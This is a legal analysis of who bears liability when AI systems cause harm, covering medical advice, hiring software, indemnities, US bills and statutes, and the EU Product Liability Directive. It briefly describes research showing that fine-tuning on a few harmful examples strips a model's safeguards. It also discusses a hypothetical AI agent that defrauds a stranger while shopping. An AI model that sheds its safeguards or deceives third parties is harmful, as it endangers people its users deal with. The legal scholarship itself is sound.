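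Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, write that the rule may protect the developer when hospital software suggests a dose to a doctor. They say the reason for the rule disappears when a chatbot advises the patient directly, because there is no doctor in between. They cite a study in which ChatGPT found no interaction between the Covid drug Paxlovid and verapamil, a heart medicine, although the combination can cause dangerously low blood pressure.

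*Reyes* suggests that the rule should also fail in some hospitals. If a developer knows that its customers' doctors approve hundreds of recommendations a day with no time to consider them, a patient could argue that nobody is making an individual judgment.

Etkin and Joralemon think a doctor may also become liable for advice a patient got from a chatbot, even if the doctor never used the chatbot. As more patients consult chatbots, a careful doctor may have to ask whether they have done so, just as doctors already ask about herbal remedies. A doctor who failed to ask could be negligent. The patient could then sue the doctor too, but the doctor's negligence would not excuse the chatbot's developer.

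### What would an adequate warning say?

Justice Groban (2024) set out California's version of the rule in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*. A maker must warn doctors about significant risks that are not generally known, but need not warn them about remote risks or risks the medical profession already knows.

By that standard, a notice that "AI can make mistakes" is almost worthless, because every doctor already knows that. A developer would have to describe the particular mistakes. If it had tested a dosing system on very few patients with kidney disease, or knew that the system sometimes invented studies to support its advice, it should say so. It would probably also have to revise its warnings after major updates, since a new version may fail in new ways.

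Even with a detailed warning, a doctor may not be able to judge the risk. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (2026), an article on AI and misdiagnosis, points out that the rule assumes the doctor can assess the risk to the patient well. When a model produces a fluent argument based on invented evidence, the developer is better able to detect the problem than a doctor in a busy clinic. *Beyond Automation* (2026) calls the rule a useful analogy that becomes strained when a clinician cannot realistically verify what the system did.

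A patient who proves that the warning was inadequate must still show that a better one would have made a difference. Michelle Himes said that electroconvulsive therapy had left her with permanent brain damage and memory loss. The device's maker argued that her case failed because her doctor testified that he would have recommended the treatment even after a stronger warning. The California Supreme Court held that she could still succeed by proving that her doctor would have passed on the stronger warning and that a prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment despite his recommendation. This may be harder to prove about AI, because a doctor who explains a treatment's risks may not mention the software that suggested it.

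The court did not decide what happens if the doctor would never have read the warning. That question could matter a lot for AI if the developer sends its documentation to the department that buys the hospital's software and the doctors never see it.

It is uncertain whether courts will apply the rule to AI in this way. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* finds little case law on injuries from medical AI and no clear framework for claims against its developers. Tschider (2025), in *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries*, fears that courts will rely too heavily on regulators' approval and doctors' expertise, leaving injured patients without compensation.

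### A lawyer who did not check

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for legal research, and it invented several court decisions. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the document that cited them. He had read it for style but had not looked up any of the cases.

In his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge Castel (2023) saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers have a "gatekeeping role" and must ensure that what they file is accurate. Schwartz had searched for one of the decisions and couldn't find it, but relied on it anyway. When Avianca and then the judge questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them for weeks and submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had made up. Castel found they had acted in bad faith. His order in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*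 (2023) imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, and required them to send letters to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions.

The case is good authority that professionals cannot blame the software for their own failure to check its output. It does not establish that this failure frees the developer from liability, because OpenAI was not a party and nobody asked the judge to divide a loss. The output was also unusually easy to check, since anyone can look up a citation in a few minutes. A doctor usually has no equivalent way to look up whether a recommended dose is right for a particular patient.

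### Can people catch the mistakes?

The legal scholar Andrew Selbst, in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), argued that the difficulty of spotting an AI's errors undermines negligence law. If a reasonable doctor could not have known that a particular recommendation was wrong, the doctor was not careless. Selbst added that a system that needs constant supervision may demand more attention than people can give.

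Suppose a system makes a serious mistake once in 200 cases and a doctor reviews 40 cases a day. The doctor will see about one mistake a week among 199 good recommendations, and so will have little practice in doubting the system. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists under conditions that should have made mistakes easier to notice. The radiologists read 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to less than 50%. Because the errors were planted, the experiment cannot show how often this happens in hospitals, but it shows that expertise only partly protects against following wrong suggestions.

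Price (2026), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, concludes from the wider research that clinicians are poorly prepared to supervise medical AI. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (2021) goes further, calling it a legal fiction that medical AI only ever advises. Clinicians are unlikely to catch most of its errors, particularly if their hospital has told them it outperforms them.

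The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen to the person in this position. In her account, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand and stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, although years of automation had left them with little practice at flying in such conditions.

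Elish's argument concerns blame rather than compensation. A doctor normally has malpractice insurance, so an injured patient may be well compensated under a rule that blames the doctor. But the rule is worse at preventing the next injury, because the developer, unlike the doctor, can correct the system.

### Do jurors blame a doctor for following AI?

Many lawyers expected doctors to face more liability for following unusual AI advice, because malpractice law favours standard treatment. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on 2,000 American adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and added German doctors and other German adults.

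Each participant read one version of a story about Ella, a patient with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI system recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and Ella suffered harm in every version. Participants imagined that they were deciding a malpractice case. They rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The 1,202 Americans gave these average ratings:

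| The AI recommended | Doctor accepted | Doctor rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 5.45 | 4.74 |
| Nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 5.03 |

A doctor who rejected the AI's advice gave the other dose. The doctor's rating was 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose Ella received, whichever dose that was, and 0.29 points higher when she received the standard dose, whether or not the AI had recommended it. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, the doctor was rated about the same for accepting or rejecting the advice. The 248 German doctors were more lenient overall, but they also rated rejecting standard advice (5.31) below accepting it (6.03).

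The differences were small and came from answers to a single story, and the researchers excluded nearly half of the American participants for reasons such as failing attention checks. Every average rating was above the middle of the scale, so even the lowest-rated doctor did not seem clearly careless to most people. The results are decent evidence against the fear that following AI is legally dangerous, but they are not a prediction of verdicts.

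A jury might excuse a doctor for trusting the hospital's AI system, while the judge rejects a claim that the developer failed to warn of the system's risks because the doctor was there to exercise judgment. The injured patient would then have to prove that the system was defective or carelessly designed, or that the hospital was careless in choosing it.

### When the deployer changes the system

A business that builds on a model may also cause the mistake. Suppose an online pharmacy uses a system prompt to tell a model to answer every question about doses and never refer customers to a pharmacist. If a customer is harmed after asking a question that plainly needed a pharmacist, the pharmacy's instruction is strong evidence that it was careless. The developer has a much weaker defence if the model instead gets the dose wrong, because the pharmacy never asked for false answers. As in *Getty*,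 it helps to ask whether the party who gave the instruction chose the feature that did the harm.

Fine-tuning is less straightforward, because a deployer can weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) showed that ten harmful training examples were enough to make an OpenAI model obey many dangerous requests, and that even ordinary, harmless training data weakened the safeguards somewhat. A deployer that fine-tunes a model should test it again before using it with customers. A developer that sells fine-tuning will now struggle to call this loss of safeguards unforeseeable, so it should at least warn its customers. If the deployer removes the safeguards on purpose, more of the responsibility moves to the deployer, though one could still argue from *Lopez* that the developer made them too easy to remove.

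Deployers also use systems for purposes their developers never documented. *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms* (2023) reports a proposal by Abràmoff and colleagues for medical AI that works without a clinician's judgment. The AI's maker would be liable for harm that occurs when the system is used properly and for its approved purpose, and the healthcare provider would be responsible for using it properly. If a system only assists clinicians, those who can evaluate its output independently would remain liable.

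This is sensible for software that a regulator has approved to detect one disease in one group of patients. A clinic that used such software on children after the developer had tested it only on adults would have little excuse. But a general-purpose model has no such narrow purpose. Its developer can forbid medical use in the documentation, but the ban will do little to protect it if it advertises the model to hospitals or knows that many customers ignore the rule. EU law settles some of this by giving duties to several firms along the supply chain, while American courts mostly have to rely on general legal principles.

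### Models that anyone can download

Publishing a model's weights makes the developer's liability much harder to settle. One stranger may remove the safeguards, another may fine-tune the result, and a third may build an app on it, all before the user types anything. Some of them may be anonymous, and the developer cannot recall the model.

The developer can argue that it had no power to prevent the harm when it happened, and that several free and deliberate choices came after its own. The victim can answer that the developer knowingly gave up that power. If the developer was careless because it published a dangerous model whose safeguards anyone could remove, then under the risk test the people who removed them are part of the danger, and their choices do not release the developer from liability.

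That is a good answer on proximate cause, but the victim may lose on other points. If equally capable models were already free to download, the attacker would probably have used one of those, so the publication may not be a factual cause of the harm. The victim must also show that publishing was careless. Open weights let researchers inspect a model and small companies adapt it cheaply, and a court would have to weigh those benefits against the danger. The safer alternative might be to remove some dangerous knowledge before release, and requiring that is easier to defend than banning publication.

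### *Mobley v. Workday*

Employment law has produced a clearer answer about the company that supplies the deployer's software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and that all of them rejected him. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination.

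Workday replied that it only sold software. Judge Lin (2024), in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, let the main claims continue because federal discrimination statutes define an "employer" to include any agent of an employer. The agent here is the company, not its software. Mobley alleged that employers had handed Workday their traditional job of deciding which applicants to reject. Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. She also rejected his separate theory that Workday was an employment agency, because it did not find workers for employers.

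At the hearing, Lin asked about a vendor that secretly designs its software to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers using it would not know, so they would not be discriminating intentionally. Lin worried that nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination unless the vendor were liable as the employers' agent.

The decision depends on how much the employer's instructions left for the software to decide. Lin relied on allegations that Workday's system recommended some candidates and rejected others, rather than mechanically applying criteria the employer had set. A vendor whose software only filters out applicants without a required licence would have a much better defence. The ruling doesn't free employers from liability, because they cannot escape their duties by delegating them.

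Lin was ruling only on allegations, and ordinary tort law has no equivalent of the statutory words "any agent". But Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that the judge again refused to dismiss the claims in June 2026. Sunil (2026) reports in *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software* that these claims included disability discrimination and breaches of California employment law.

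### Who has promised to pay?

A contract between a developer and a deployer often includes an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses, including money that party has to pay to others. A developer may require a hospital that uses its model to cover claims arising from that use. A developer can also indemnify its customers. In 2023, Microsoft promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over the output of its Copilot assistants if they used the built-in content filters and did not try to infringe. The customer's instructions therefore help determine whether Microsoft pays.

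An indemnity does not bind the victim, who never agreed to it. Suppose a patient wins $1 million from a developer, and the hospital has promised to reimburse the developer for up to $250,000. The patient can still collect the full $1 million from the developer, which then recovers $250,000 from the hospital and bears the other $750,000. If the hospital is bankrupt, the developer may have to bear nearly the full $1 million.

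Courts also limit these promises. Many American courts will not make one company pay for another's carelessness unless the contract says so clearly, and they generally refuse to enforce an indemnity for deliberate wrongdoing. A small clinic may have little choice about the terms. If it accepts an uncapped indemnity for a model it cannot inspect, it could have to pay for the developer's mistakes even if a jury blames the developer.

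## What do statutes and bills say about the human in between?

Unlike a contract, a statute can take away the rights of a victim who never signed it. Since 2025, legislators in Congress and several American states have written rules on misuse, autonomy and human intervention in AI cases. Many of these rules only let a government lawyer fine a company, so they don't change an injured person's claims. The bills that would change private claims most have not become law. The European Union has gone further, adopting a directive that bars a company from paying a victim less because someone else also helped cause the harm.

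### New York's three conditions

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which covered companies that had spent more than $100 million training their largest models. Under the text in the New York State Senate's *RAISE act* (2025), a developer could not release a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, that the developer's model had caused or materially enabled. The harm also had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

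The legislature added a rule for harm inflicted by "an intervening human actor". Such harm would count as the result of the developer's activities only if:

- those activities were a substantial factor in bringing it about;
- the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities;
- a different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced it.

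Requiring a substantial factor adds little, because American courts often use those words for factual causation. The condition on prevention resembles the usual requirement in product cases that the claimant identify a safer design. But "probable consequence" is much more demanding than ordinary foreseeability. Suppose that releasing a model creates a one-in-1,000 chance that terrorists will kill 100,000 people. The expected loss is 100 lives, which would justify expensive precautions under Learned Hand's formula even though the attack is improbable. On a strict reading, the rule would have excluded most weapons attacks, although the Act was largely about weapons. A court might have avoided that result, since older judgments often use "natural and probable consequence" to mean little more than a foreseeable one.

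The rule helped define the risks a developer had to guard against, not whether victims would be compensated. Only the state's attorney general could enforce that duty, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The legislature gave victims no right to sue under the Act, but it preserved their rights under other laws and left developers free to argue that somebody else was responsible. An injured New Yorker would still have brought an ordinary negligence claim, and the court would have applied cases such as *Derdiarian* to the later human act.

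The three conditions never took effect. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026. The amendment, printed in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), repeals the original text and replaces it from 1 January 2027. The new text omits both the rule on intervening human actors and the main duty that rule limited, the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. The rule's removal is therefore weak evidence that lawmakers wanted developers to be liable for more of what other people do.

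Under the new text, large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing "catastrophic risk". The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. One listed route to such harm is expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, which presupposes a person who receives the help. A developer's plan must therefore cover malicious users, even though their choice would come between the model and the deaths. The plan may leave out information already available elsewhere in much the same form, unless the only other source is another general-purpose AI model. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), California defines catastrophic risk identically in SB 53, its own law on the most advanced models.

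The maximum penalties fall to $1 million and $3 million, and victims still have no right to sue under the Act. But the published plans could help them indirectly. If a company wrote in its plan that it blocked a certain class of requests and then answered one, the victim would have good evidence in a negligence claim that the company had foreseen the danger and knew how to reduce it.

### California's ban on blaming the machine

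The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), known as AB 316, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by asserting that the system "autonomously caused the harm". EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* gives the effective date as 1 January 2026. Because the ban covers users as well as companies, a person like Sebastian Heyneman, if sued in California over what his AI agent had done, could not argue that the agent had acted by itself.

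AB 316 leaves defendants every other defence, and they may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". A developer can therefore argue that a user's crime was a superseding cause, that no reasonable company would have foreseen it, or that the user should bear most of the responsibility. The law may even make these arguments more common, since companies can no longer blame the model instead.

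California legislators addressed the autonomy defence before any court had tested it, according to a committee analyst in the State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025). The analyst wrote that AI companies had instead relied on other defences, such as free speech and section 230. In the analyst's hypothetical example, a company skips safety tests on its navigation software to save money, and a car using the software meets an unmarked road closure, accelerates and injures a pedestrian. Under AB 316, the company cannot argue that the software's "decision" to accelerate was an independent cause. The pedestrian still has to prove that the company's design or testing was at fault.

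TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the bill would create strict liability because it excluded arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error. That would have been a serious flaw, but the final text expressly preserves arguments about foreseeability and user error, and defendants can still answer a negligence claim with evidence of careful design.

A developer is barred from arguing that its model acted autonomously, but it can still argue that no careful engineer could have foreseen what the model did. Judges may find the two arguments hard to separate, because an expert on the unpredictability of neural networks could testify in support of either. The foreseeability argument should fail if the developer ought to have expected that general kind of conduct.

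The reference to another "person or entity" probably also prevents a California jury from assigning the AI system a share of the fault, because the statute defines AI as a system and does not make it a legal entity. But jurors may then blame the victim instead of a company, as some did in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues.

### When someone else misuses the system in Texas

Texas has enacted the broadest protection for a company whose system another person misuses. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to encourage suicide, violence or other crime. A defendant is not liable if another person uses its system in a prohibited way, even if the misuse was foreseeable and the defendant did nothing to prevent it.

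However, this protection applies only when the attorney general sues for a penalty or an injunction. The penalties run from $10,000 to $200,000 for each violation, plus a daily amount if the violation continues, and a company has 60 days to correct the problem before the state can sue. A victim's negligence claim is a different kind of lawsuit, so the protection does not cover it.

The chapter provides no basis for a private lawsuit over a violation of the chapter "or any other law". A defendant could argue that the last four words bar private claims generally. The better reading is that the chapter creates no new claims, since a legislature that wanted to abolish negligence suits against AI companies would be unlikely to do so in a passing phrase.

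In most cases, the protection makes no difference even to the attorney general, because a company that never aimed to encourage crime has not broken the rule. It would matter most if a company deliberately built a chatbot to encourage violence and a customer then used it that way. Read literally, the protection would excuse the company because of the customer's use, which would defeat the purpose of the prohibition. A Texas court will more likely decide that the protection covers only violations by others and that the company is still liable for its own.

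### Bills that would protect developers from victims' claims

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would limit private claims as well. Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, a developer of a frontier model would not be liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify for this protection, the developer would have to publish its safety protocol and a transparency report. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill, and that critical harms would include at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, at least $1 billion of property damage, and a bad actor's use of AI to develop a weapon of mass destruction.

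The number of victims could therefore change the legal standard. If a careless developer's model helped an attacker injure 99 people, the victims could sue the developer for negligence. If it helped injure 100, they might all have to prove that the developer was reckless, which is much harder. Companies might reasonably fear damages that no insurer would cover, but this rule would address that fear by making it harder for victims of the largest disasters to win compensation.

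SB 3444 has stalled. Experts told Fortune (2026) that it was unlikely to pass, and the Senate sent it back to its Assignments committee on 22 May 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Fortune also describes a rival bill, SB 3261, which would make developers liable if their model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress, and which expressly includes self-harm. That would bear directly on cases such as *Raine*, where the company blames the child's own conduct. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes another Illinois bill, then awaiting the governor's signature, that would require annual safety audits by outsiders but includes no private right to sue.

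The *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), a bill Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in the U.S. Senate, would make a developer immune from civil liability for its system's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the system to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish the instructions that shape the system's behaviour and a model card describing how it trained and tested the system, and tell professionals about known limitations and failures. If the developer discovered a serious new kind of failure and did not update its documents within 30 days, it would lose immunity for later harm that the delay caused.

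In her office's press release *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), Senator Cynthia Lummis denied that the RISE Act would create blanket immunity and stressed that licensed professionals would be ultimately responsible for their advice. The bill would still protect developers much more than the learned intermediary rule, which covers only warnings. It would also block claims over careless design and testing, unless the developer was reckless or committed wilful misconduct.

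The bill's definition of an error includes false or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm, so a developer could be immune from liability even for a danger it should have anticipated. If the doctor had acted reasonably in trusting the system, the patient might have nobody to sue.

A patient might overcome the immunity by arguing that the doctor was not a learned professional, a term that covers only people who exercise independent judgment when they use their tools. A doctor who approves recommendations without considering them may not qualify, for much the same reason that the drug maker lost in *Reyes*. The developer's immunity would then depend on facts about the hospital that the developer might know little about.

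The RISE Act was supposed to take effect on 1 December 2025. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) lists it as still in committee.

### The AI LEAD Act and foreseeable misuse

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill proposed by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, takes nearly the opposite approach. It would let injured people sue developers in federal court. A developer would be strictly liable if its system was defective and unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner", and the defect was a proximate cause of the harm. Claimants could also sue over careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product.

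Claims over careless design would usually require proof of a reasonable alternative design. The design would include any unexpected skills or behaviour in the system, so a developer could not treat an unplanned ability as separate from its product. The developer would have no duty to warn of obvious dangers, but courts would presume that a danger was not obvious to a user under 18.

The bill defines a deployer more broadly than usual, to include anyone who uses an AI system for personal purposes. A deployer who intentionally misuses a system, contrary to its intended use, would be liable in the same way as a developer if the misuse was "the proximate cause" of the harm. In the poisoning case, the man who posed as a nurse would be liable as a deployer. The developer could also be liable if the man's flatmate could show that the lie was foreseeable and the system unreasonably dangerous.

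Under Durbin and Hawley's bill, a defect has to be only *a* proximate cause, while a deployer's misuse has to be *the* proximate cause. The developer could argue that once a court finds that the poisoner's misuse was the proximate cause, no other proximate cause is left. The flatmate has the better argument, because Durbin and Hawley did not write "sole proximate cause", the phrase Congress used for crimes with defective guns, and their bill has a section on cases where a developer and a deployer both contributed.

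Whether a use counts as misuse would depend partly on what the developer intended. A use that the developer intends cannot be misuse, and if the developer specifies no intended use, a court would infer one from how it marketed and distributed the system. A company that advertises a chatbot for almost anything would struggle to describe an unwise medical question as misuse. Its terms of use might help show what it intended, but they could not unreasonably limit its liability.

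A deployer would also be liable as a developer if it made a substantial modification, meaning a deliberate change that altered the system's purpose, function or design and that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. The developer would escape strict liability only for harm caused *solely* by such a change. Removing safeguards through a fine-tuning service that the developer sells would probably not count as a substantial modification, because the developer can anticipate it.

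The AI LEAD Act would cover any lawsuit started after it became law, even if the harm came earlier, according to the sponsors' summary (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*). It is still a bill, and BillTrack50 (2025) lists its referral to the Judiciary Committee on 29 September 2025 as the last action. A similar state bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), would make a deployer liable for intentional misuse only if the misuse went against the developer's express warranty.

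### Rhode Island's strict liability for conduct nobody wanted

Under a Rhode Island bill, a developer's liability would depend largely on whether the user was at fault. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026) would make a developer liable, however careful it had been, if its system caused an injury through conduct that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime in an adult human. This would apply only if neither the user nor any company that modified the system or built software around it had intended that conduct or caused it through negligence. Senator Victoria Gu, one of the sponsors, said an earlier version concerned harm "that the user never intended", according to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025).

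The rule would work well in Ramakrishnan's example of an agent that defrauds a stranger while shopping for a party. If the user had been careful, the stranger could recover from the developer without proving fault. Courts could also presume that the agent had the state of mind fraud requires if a human behaving the same way would have had it. This would close the gap in fraud law that worries Ayres and Balkin.

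But if the user carelessly ignored a warning about the agent, and this helped cause the fraud, the developer would no longer be strictly liable for any of the loss, even if the user's mistake was minor compared with the agent's conduct. The stranger would have to sue the user or prove that the developer was negligent. Developers would have a strong incentive to search the user's instructions for a mistake.

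The previous year's bill, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), was narrower in most respects. It applied only to very large models, protected only people who had not used the system, and excluded conduct that the user could reasonably have anticipated. The 2026 bill drops those limits but gives developers a defence that could leave some victims worse off than they are now.

Both versions protect a developer whose system met the standard of care for humans who do the same job. The 2025 version made this a defence only to the new strict liability, but the 2026 version makes it an absolute defence, even to liability under the existing common law. In Ramakrishnan's mushroom example, a developer that had carelessly supplied a faulty database could therefore escape even an ordinary negligence claim. In the poisoning case, a careful human pharmacist might have believed that the man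 was a nurse. If so, the flatmate would lose a negligence claim that might succeed today.

Industry groups opposed the bill for other reasons. Christopher Gilrein of TechNet testified that the presumption about mental states was an unworkable legal fiction, because AI systems produce statistical outputs and have no intentions (Gilrein, 2026). This is not a strong objection to a rule on compensation, because a court can compare what a system did with what a fraudster would have done without deciding whether the system has a mind. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) made the better point that a model's original developer often has little control over how others use it. The bill would excuse the developer if one of those others was negligent, but not if everyone who adapted the model was careful and it still did harm. That could be a heavy burden for a developer that had published the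 model's weights years earlier. LegiPlex's *Rhode Island House Bill H8052* (2026) lists no action after the bill's introduction in February.

### The European Union's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law. Under the directive, software is a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. American courts still disagree about whether software is a product. England is not bound by the directive and keeps a 1987 statute based on the EU's older one.

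A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product, not just how its maker intended them to use it. The directive's preamble extends this to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the foreseeable behaviour of children. Courts must also consider a system's ability to learn new behaviour after its release. Under the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes.

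The directive's most important rule for the human in between is that a third party's act does not reduce or exclude the manufacturer's liability to the victim when a defect also helped cause the damage. The preamble gives the example of a criminal who exploits a security weakness. If the weakness made the product less safe than the public could expect, the manufacturer must compensate the victim in full, though national law may let it recover money from the criminal.

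A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the victims were themselves at fault, for example because they carelessly failed to install a safety update. In the sample case of the toxic dose, the innocent user could recover in full if the chatbot was defective, while the user who ignored a plain warning might recover less or nothing.

The flatmate's case is harder. Once the flatmate has proved that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused the poisoning, the poisoner's crime cannot reduce the developer's liability. The developer would therefore focus on denying the defect, and could argue that deliberate murder is not the reasonable misuse described in the preamble. The flatmate could reply that hackers are criminals too, and that people are entitled to expect a chatbot to withstand an obvious lie. The directive does not settle the question. In practice, it shifts the argument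 from what the poisoner chose to do to how safe the developer should have made the system.

Claimants face a further obstacle when a product's words cause the harm. Under the directive's preamble, information is not a product, so the directive does not cover the contents of an e-book. In *KRONE* (2021), decided under the older directive, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The EU Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's developer will probably compare its product to the newspaper, much as an American developer would use *Winter*. But a chatbot is software that produces a new answer for each user, so a court could find the defect in the software rather than in the answer.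 No court appears to have settled the point.

The directive also makes a business liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market or into service. The business can escape liability if the defect is in a part that the modification did not affect. A modification can be substantial if it changes the product's purpose or performance in a way that was not foreseen in the original risk assessment, and it creates or increases a danger.

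A developer cannot always pass its liability on in this way. Its control includes modifications by others that it authorises or agrees to, so a company that sells fine-tuning may remain liable for the result alongside its customer. A company that can still update its software also cannot avoid liability by showing that a defect appeared only after release, if the defect came from an update or from the lack of an update needed for safety.

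These rights are strong, but only a limited group of victims has them. Only people can claim, not companies, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and certain damage to property or data. The directive would not cover Heyneman's financial loss or Mark Walters's damaged reputation. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which will protect some people who publish model weights.

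### Advice that a person chooses to follow

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue for negligence under national law. A claimant who had proved the defendant's fault could have asked the court to presume that this fault led to the AI system's harmful output, or to its failure to produce one. The claimant would also have had to show that the fault had probably influenced the system and that the output, or the lack of one, had caused the damage. The defendant could then have tried to disprove the presumed link.

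The Commission did not intend this help for cases where the AI only gave information or advice and a person considered it before acting. According to a recital, an explanatory paragraph in the proposal's preamble, the damage in such cases can be traced to the person's act because the AI's output does not come between that act and the damage. Causation is therefore no harder to prove than it would be without AI.

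That is true if a patient sues the doctor who followed a system's bad advice. It is wrong, or at least incomplete, if the patient sues the developer. The patient would then have to show that some failure in training or testing led to this particular recommendation. The presumption was supposed to solve that difficulty, and the doctor's involvement doesn't reduce it. The recital would also have caused problems in many chatbot cases, including those where users followed advice about their own medicine.

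The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims over AI therefore still depend on each member state's rules about proof and later human acts.

The EU's AI Act, a regulation on the safety of AI systems, deals with misuse before any harm occurs. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must assess and address the dangers of such misuse. The provider must also design the system so that people can oversee it, and help them stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much.

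A deployer can take on the provider's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. A recruiter that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for rejecting applicants could be in this position. The AI Act gives injured people no right to compensation, but it can help them get compensation under the Product Liability Directive. If a product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered, the court must presume the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

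### Deliberate misuse under each text

The statutes and bills differ most on cases where a user sets out to do harm and injures someone else. Where the table refers to ordinary law, a court would apply its existing rules on duty, negligence and superseding causes.

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Result when a user deliberately misuses the system |
|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 version | Replaced before it took effect | The harm counts against the developer only if all three conditions are met; ordinary law governs compensation |
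| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Large developers must plan for some catastrophic misuse; ordinary law governs compensation |
| California AB 316 | In force | The developer cannot blame the AI's autonomy but can still blame the user |
| Texas AI statute | In force | The state cannot penalise a company for another person's prohibited use; ordinary law governs compensation |
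| AI LEAD Act | Bill in a Senate committee | The developer is liable if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable and a defect was a proximate cause; the user can be liable too |
| RISE Act | Bill in a Senate committee | Ordinary law applies if the misuse was outside a professional's work for a client |
| Rhode Island H 8052 | Bill, with no action listed after its introduction | No strict liability; a negligence claim remains unless the system met the human standard of care |
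| Illinois SB 3444 | Stalled in the state Senate | For critical harms, a developer that published its safety documents is liable only if it was reckless or acted intentionally |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 | If a defect helped to cause the injury, the developer owes the victim full compensation |
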